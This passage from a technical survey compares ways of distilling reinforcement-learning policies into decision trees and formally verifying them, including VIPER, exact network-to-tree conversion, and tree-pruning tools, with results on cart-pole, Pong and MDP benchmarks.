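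"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves a bound for a version of VIPER without trees. With enough training rounds, the student's expected return falls short of the teacher's by at most about T × ℓ, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ℓ is the average weighted training error. The corresponding bound for DAGGER has an extra factor, which can grow in proportion to T if one mistake can forfeit all later reward. The proof requires a convex training problem, and fitting a tree is not one, so the bound motivates VIPER but does not apply to it. Even where the bound applies, it covers only the expected return, so the student could still fail from an unlikely start state.

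### The price of a better score

The Atari Pong experiments in the same paper show how tree size grows with the score. The score ranges from −21 to 21, and the table gives the smallest tree that reached each level.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

With VIPER, gaining the last point of the game score made the tree six times larger. Plain imitation with DAGGER needed far more nodes for the same score, presumably because many of them copy decisions that hardly affect the game.

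The extra nodes also slow down verification. Checking robustness at one state took just under 2.9 seconds for the 769-node tree and between 36 and 40 seconds for the 7,967-node tree, which is about thirteen times as long for about ten times as many nodes. Much of this time is probably avoidable. Bastani and colleagues solve a linear program for each leaf with a different action, but for axis-aligned tests, the single walk through the tree that Chen and colleagues describe gives the same answer.

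Bastani and colleagues ran the much slower Reluplex checks on a separately trained network, not on the policy that the trees imitate. That policy plays from screen images, while the trees use seven numbers extracted from them, so the separate network was trained on those seven numbers. Reluplex also located the nearest state with a different action only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The tree was faster to check, but the experiment does not measure what distilling the original policy gained or lost.

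The trees grow quickly as tasks become more complex. In half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, or 96% of its teacher's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no closed-loop proof for this tree. A mixed-integer program with one binary variable per leaf per step would need about 976,000 binary variables for 200 steps, before adding any equations for the robot's body.

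Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, limited their distilled trees to 1,024 leaves and compared them with stronger teachers.

| Task | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 488 | 500 |
| Mountain-car | −102 | −101 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walking) | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The tree kept only 56% of its teacher's return on half-cheetah, although it scored higher than the larger tree of Bastani and colleagues. The percentage therefore depends on the quality of both the teacher and the tree. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves caused the losses on half-cheetah and Walker2d.

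Most of the closed-loop proofs for trees are for cart-pole and mountain-car, where a small tree scores almost as well as the original policy, so there is little trade-off between fidelity and ease of verification. Neither paper attempts a closed-loop proof for the tasks where a better score requires thousands of leaves.

### Trees that match the network exactly

Exact conversion loses no fidelity. The algorithm of Chang and colleagues converts networks that use ReLU neurons and choose from a finite list of actions. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. Starting from the whole state space, the algorithm considers one neuron at a time and adds a test on the boundary where that neuron's input changes sign. The neuron's output is 0 on one side of the boundary and a linear function of the state on the other. Once the algorithm has considered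 every neuron, all the network's outputs are linear within each region, and a few more tests determine which is largest. Before adding a test, the algorithm solves linear programs to check that states exist on both sides, and it skips the test if one side is empty.

The size bound comes from counting regions. A layer with w neurons contributes at most w boundaries within any region left by the previous layers. In n dimensions, w flat boundaries divide space into at most

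R = C(w, 0) + C(w, 1) + … + C(w, n)

pieces, where C(w, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from w. With H hidden layers of width w and m possible actions, the tree has at most R^H × 2^m nodes. If n, H and m are fixed, this grows in proportion to w^(nH). The bound is polynomial in the width, whereas the worst-case size in earlier conversion methods was exponential, but the exponent is the number of state variables times the number of hidden layers.

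| State variables | Hidden layers | Actions | Upper bound on nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (cart-pole) | one of width 8 | 2 | 652 |
| 4 (cart-pole) | two of width 8 | 2 | 106,276 |
| 2 (mountain-car) | two of width 32 | 3 | 2.2 million |
| 4 (cart-pole) | two of width 64 | 2 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 7 (Atari Pong) | two of width 64 | 3 | 4 × 10^18 |

The first three rows describe networks that Chang and colleagues tested, and the last two apply the formula to larger networks. With two hidden layers, doubling the width multiplies the bound by about 2^8 = 256 for cart-pole and about 2^14 = 16,384 for Pong.

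Actual trees can be much smaller, because the algorithm leaves out every branch that no state can reach. It converted each network in the experiments in less than 60 seconds. As expected from the bound, the cart-pole trees grew faster with network size than the mountain-car trees.

In exact arithmetic, these trees choose the same action as the original network in every state. But their leaf regions have slanted sides, so verifiers cannot use the shortcuts that work for boxes, and the closed-loop speed-up on cart-pole was at most twofold. A deployed network also rounds its intermediate results, so it could choose a different action from the tree in states very close to a boundary.

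The method does not cover networks that output continuous forces, such as those for the half-cheetah task. Covering them would require a bound on the difference between the network's outputs and the tree's.

### Whether small or high-scoring trees are safer

König and colleagues' experiments with VIPER on cart-pole give little support to the idea that a small tree is safer because it has fewer branches that could contain a mistake. They distilled three trees for each limit of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 leaves. Of these 21 trees, 20 had real failures, so at least two of the three trees failed at every size limit.

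A high return was not a reliable sign of safety either, even though the cart-pole reward closely matches the safety property. The controller earns one point for every step until it fails, up to 500. König and colleagues selected six trees with an average return of at least 490 in 30 test runs. Three came from VIPER and had depths 3, 9 and 10, and the other three had depth 7 and were trained directly with reinforcement learning. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one it got no further than step 27. It proved all six safe for 10 steps, so a proof over the horizon Bastani and colleagues used would not have distinguished between them.

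Simulation confirmed that the depth-3 and depth-10 trees can fail. The depth-10 tree failed from only 12 of the 100 million sampled start states. Failures this rare can lower the average return by at most 0.00006 points out of 500, which is too little to notice in a test.

By elimination, the depth-9 tree must be the only one of the 21 without a known failure. If the start states were independent samples, 100 million runs without a failure would put its failure rate below about 3 in 100 million, with 95% confidence. This is strong statistical evidence, but a small region of start states could still be unsafe.

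Return can even fall as verified safety improves. When König and colleagues retrained their depth-7 cart-pole trees on counterexamples, the trees passed verification for more steps on average, but their mean return fell from 496 to 423. The median return was still 492 at the end, so a minority of trees must account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training runs ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. On mountain-car, the mean return instead rose from 84 to 92 as more start positions passed verification.

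### Shrinking trees at a known loss

For systems with finitely many states, the performance lost by shrinking a tree can be calculated exactly. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which an action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. A model checker can compute the probability that a given tree reaches the goal instead of estimating it from sample runs.

*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build trees whose value is within a chosen tolerance ε of the optimum. The tool first computes an optimal policy and removes states where the decision has little or no effect, such as those the policy never reaches and those where every action is equally good. It then fits a small tree to the remaining states and model-checks it. If the loss exceeds ε, it fits another tree with less aggressive simplifications.

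In one example, a robot has to cross a hillside to a repair site without hitting obstacles. With each move, it has a 10% chance of sliding downhill instead. A tree for the complete optimal policy has 33 nodes. Omitting irrelevant states and making similar simplifications reduces this to 21 nodes without any loss. With ε = 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then along it to the right edge, then down.

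In this example, the value is the probability of arriving without hitting an obstacle, so a loss of value is a loss of safety. The five-node tree may fail up to one more time per thousand runs than the optimal policy. If a property has to hold with certainty, only ε = 0 is acceptable.

Even then, trees can sometimes be made much smaller. For a protocol that controls access to a shared resource, the tool's predecessor needed 171,373 nodes to record an optimal decision for every state. Kinská and colleagues found a single-node tree that is just as good, because the goal can be reached with certainty from every reachable state. Nearly all of the larger tree recorded decisions that did not matter for the property. The best trees had at most 15 nodes on 15 of the 38 benchmarks with ε = 0, on 28 with ε = 0.000001 and on 30 with ε = 0.01.

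The tool's running time includes model checking, but the paper does not compare how long large and small trees take to verify. A smaller tree would not necessarily be faster to check in this setting. The model checker works through the states that the system can reach once the tree has fixed the action in every state, and the number of reachable states depends on the tree's decisions rather than its size. Repeated checks do limit pruning. The tool checks a separate candidate tree for every possible removal, which takes long enough that it prunes only trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

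*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes the maximum depth and searches for the best tree within it. The tool, dtPaynt, starts with the set of all such trees. It computes the best policy whose action in each state is one that some tree in the set would choose there. This policy may not correspond to any single tree, but no tree in the set can do better. If the policy is no better than the best tree found so far, dtPaynt discards the set. Otherwise, Z3 checks whether a tree in the set represents the policy exactly. If none does, dtPaynt splits the set and continues with the parts.

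In a small maze, the optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. The search is slow, and it reached the 20-minute limit in most of Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparisons with another search tool. That time is for finding the tree, so it does not show how much the smaller tree would speed up a later proof.

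### Searching and pruning by simulation

Cart-pole and mountain-car have continuous states, so these exact calculations do not apply to them directly. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) looks for small trees using only a simulator. It allows a finite list of thresholds for each variable and goes through all trees up to a chosen size. With 20 thresholds for each of cart-pole's four variables, there are 80 possible tests. A tree with three tests has four leaves, so with two possible actions there are 80³ × 2⁴, or about 8 million, trees of each shape.

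The method avoids simulating many of these trees. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≥ 1, and the smallest x that passed during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not change any decision, so the run would be identical, and the next threshold to try is above 2.3. For cart-pole trees of depth 2, skipping such trees reduced the number simulated from 2.2 million to 49,000 and the time from 3.1 to 0.2 seconds. The time still grows steeply with tree size, from 0.1 seconds with a maximum of three tests to 40 seconds with a maximum of six.

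The search finds the best tree for the start states it tries, at most 100 in the experiments. Demirović and colleagues do not verify the trees for a continuous set of start states and describe such verification as orthogonal to their work. Their small trees would be natural inputs for the reachability method that Schilling, Lukina and others developed in 2023.

Ringer and Tokic also rely on simulation, but they start with a large distilled tree and cut it down. Their main method counts how often test runs visit each node and removes the least visited nodes in batches. If the average return drops too far, it restores the batch and tries again with half of it. On cart-pole, this reduced the tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On a lunar landing task, the return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. The returns varied widely between runs, so part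 of this pattern may be due to chance.

Removing rarely visited nodes is risky if the tree has to be safe from every start state. Ringer and Tokic test the tree after each removal because they recognise that some of these nodes are crucial for the return. But a branch may be needed only in situations as rare as the 12 failures in 100 million starts. The test runs would almost never visit such a branch, so removing it would leave the measured return unchanged. Only a new proof could show that the pruned tree is still safe, and Ringer and Tokic do not attempt one.
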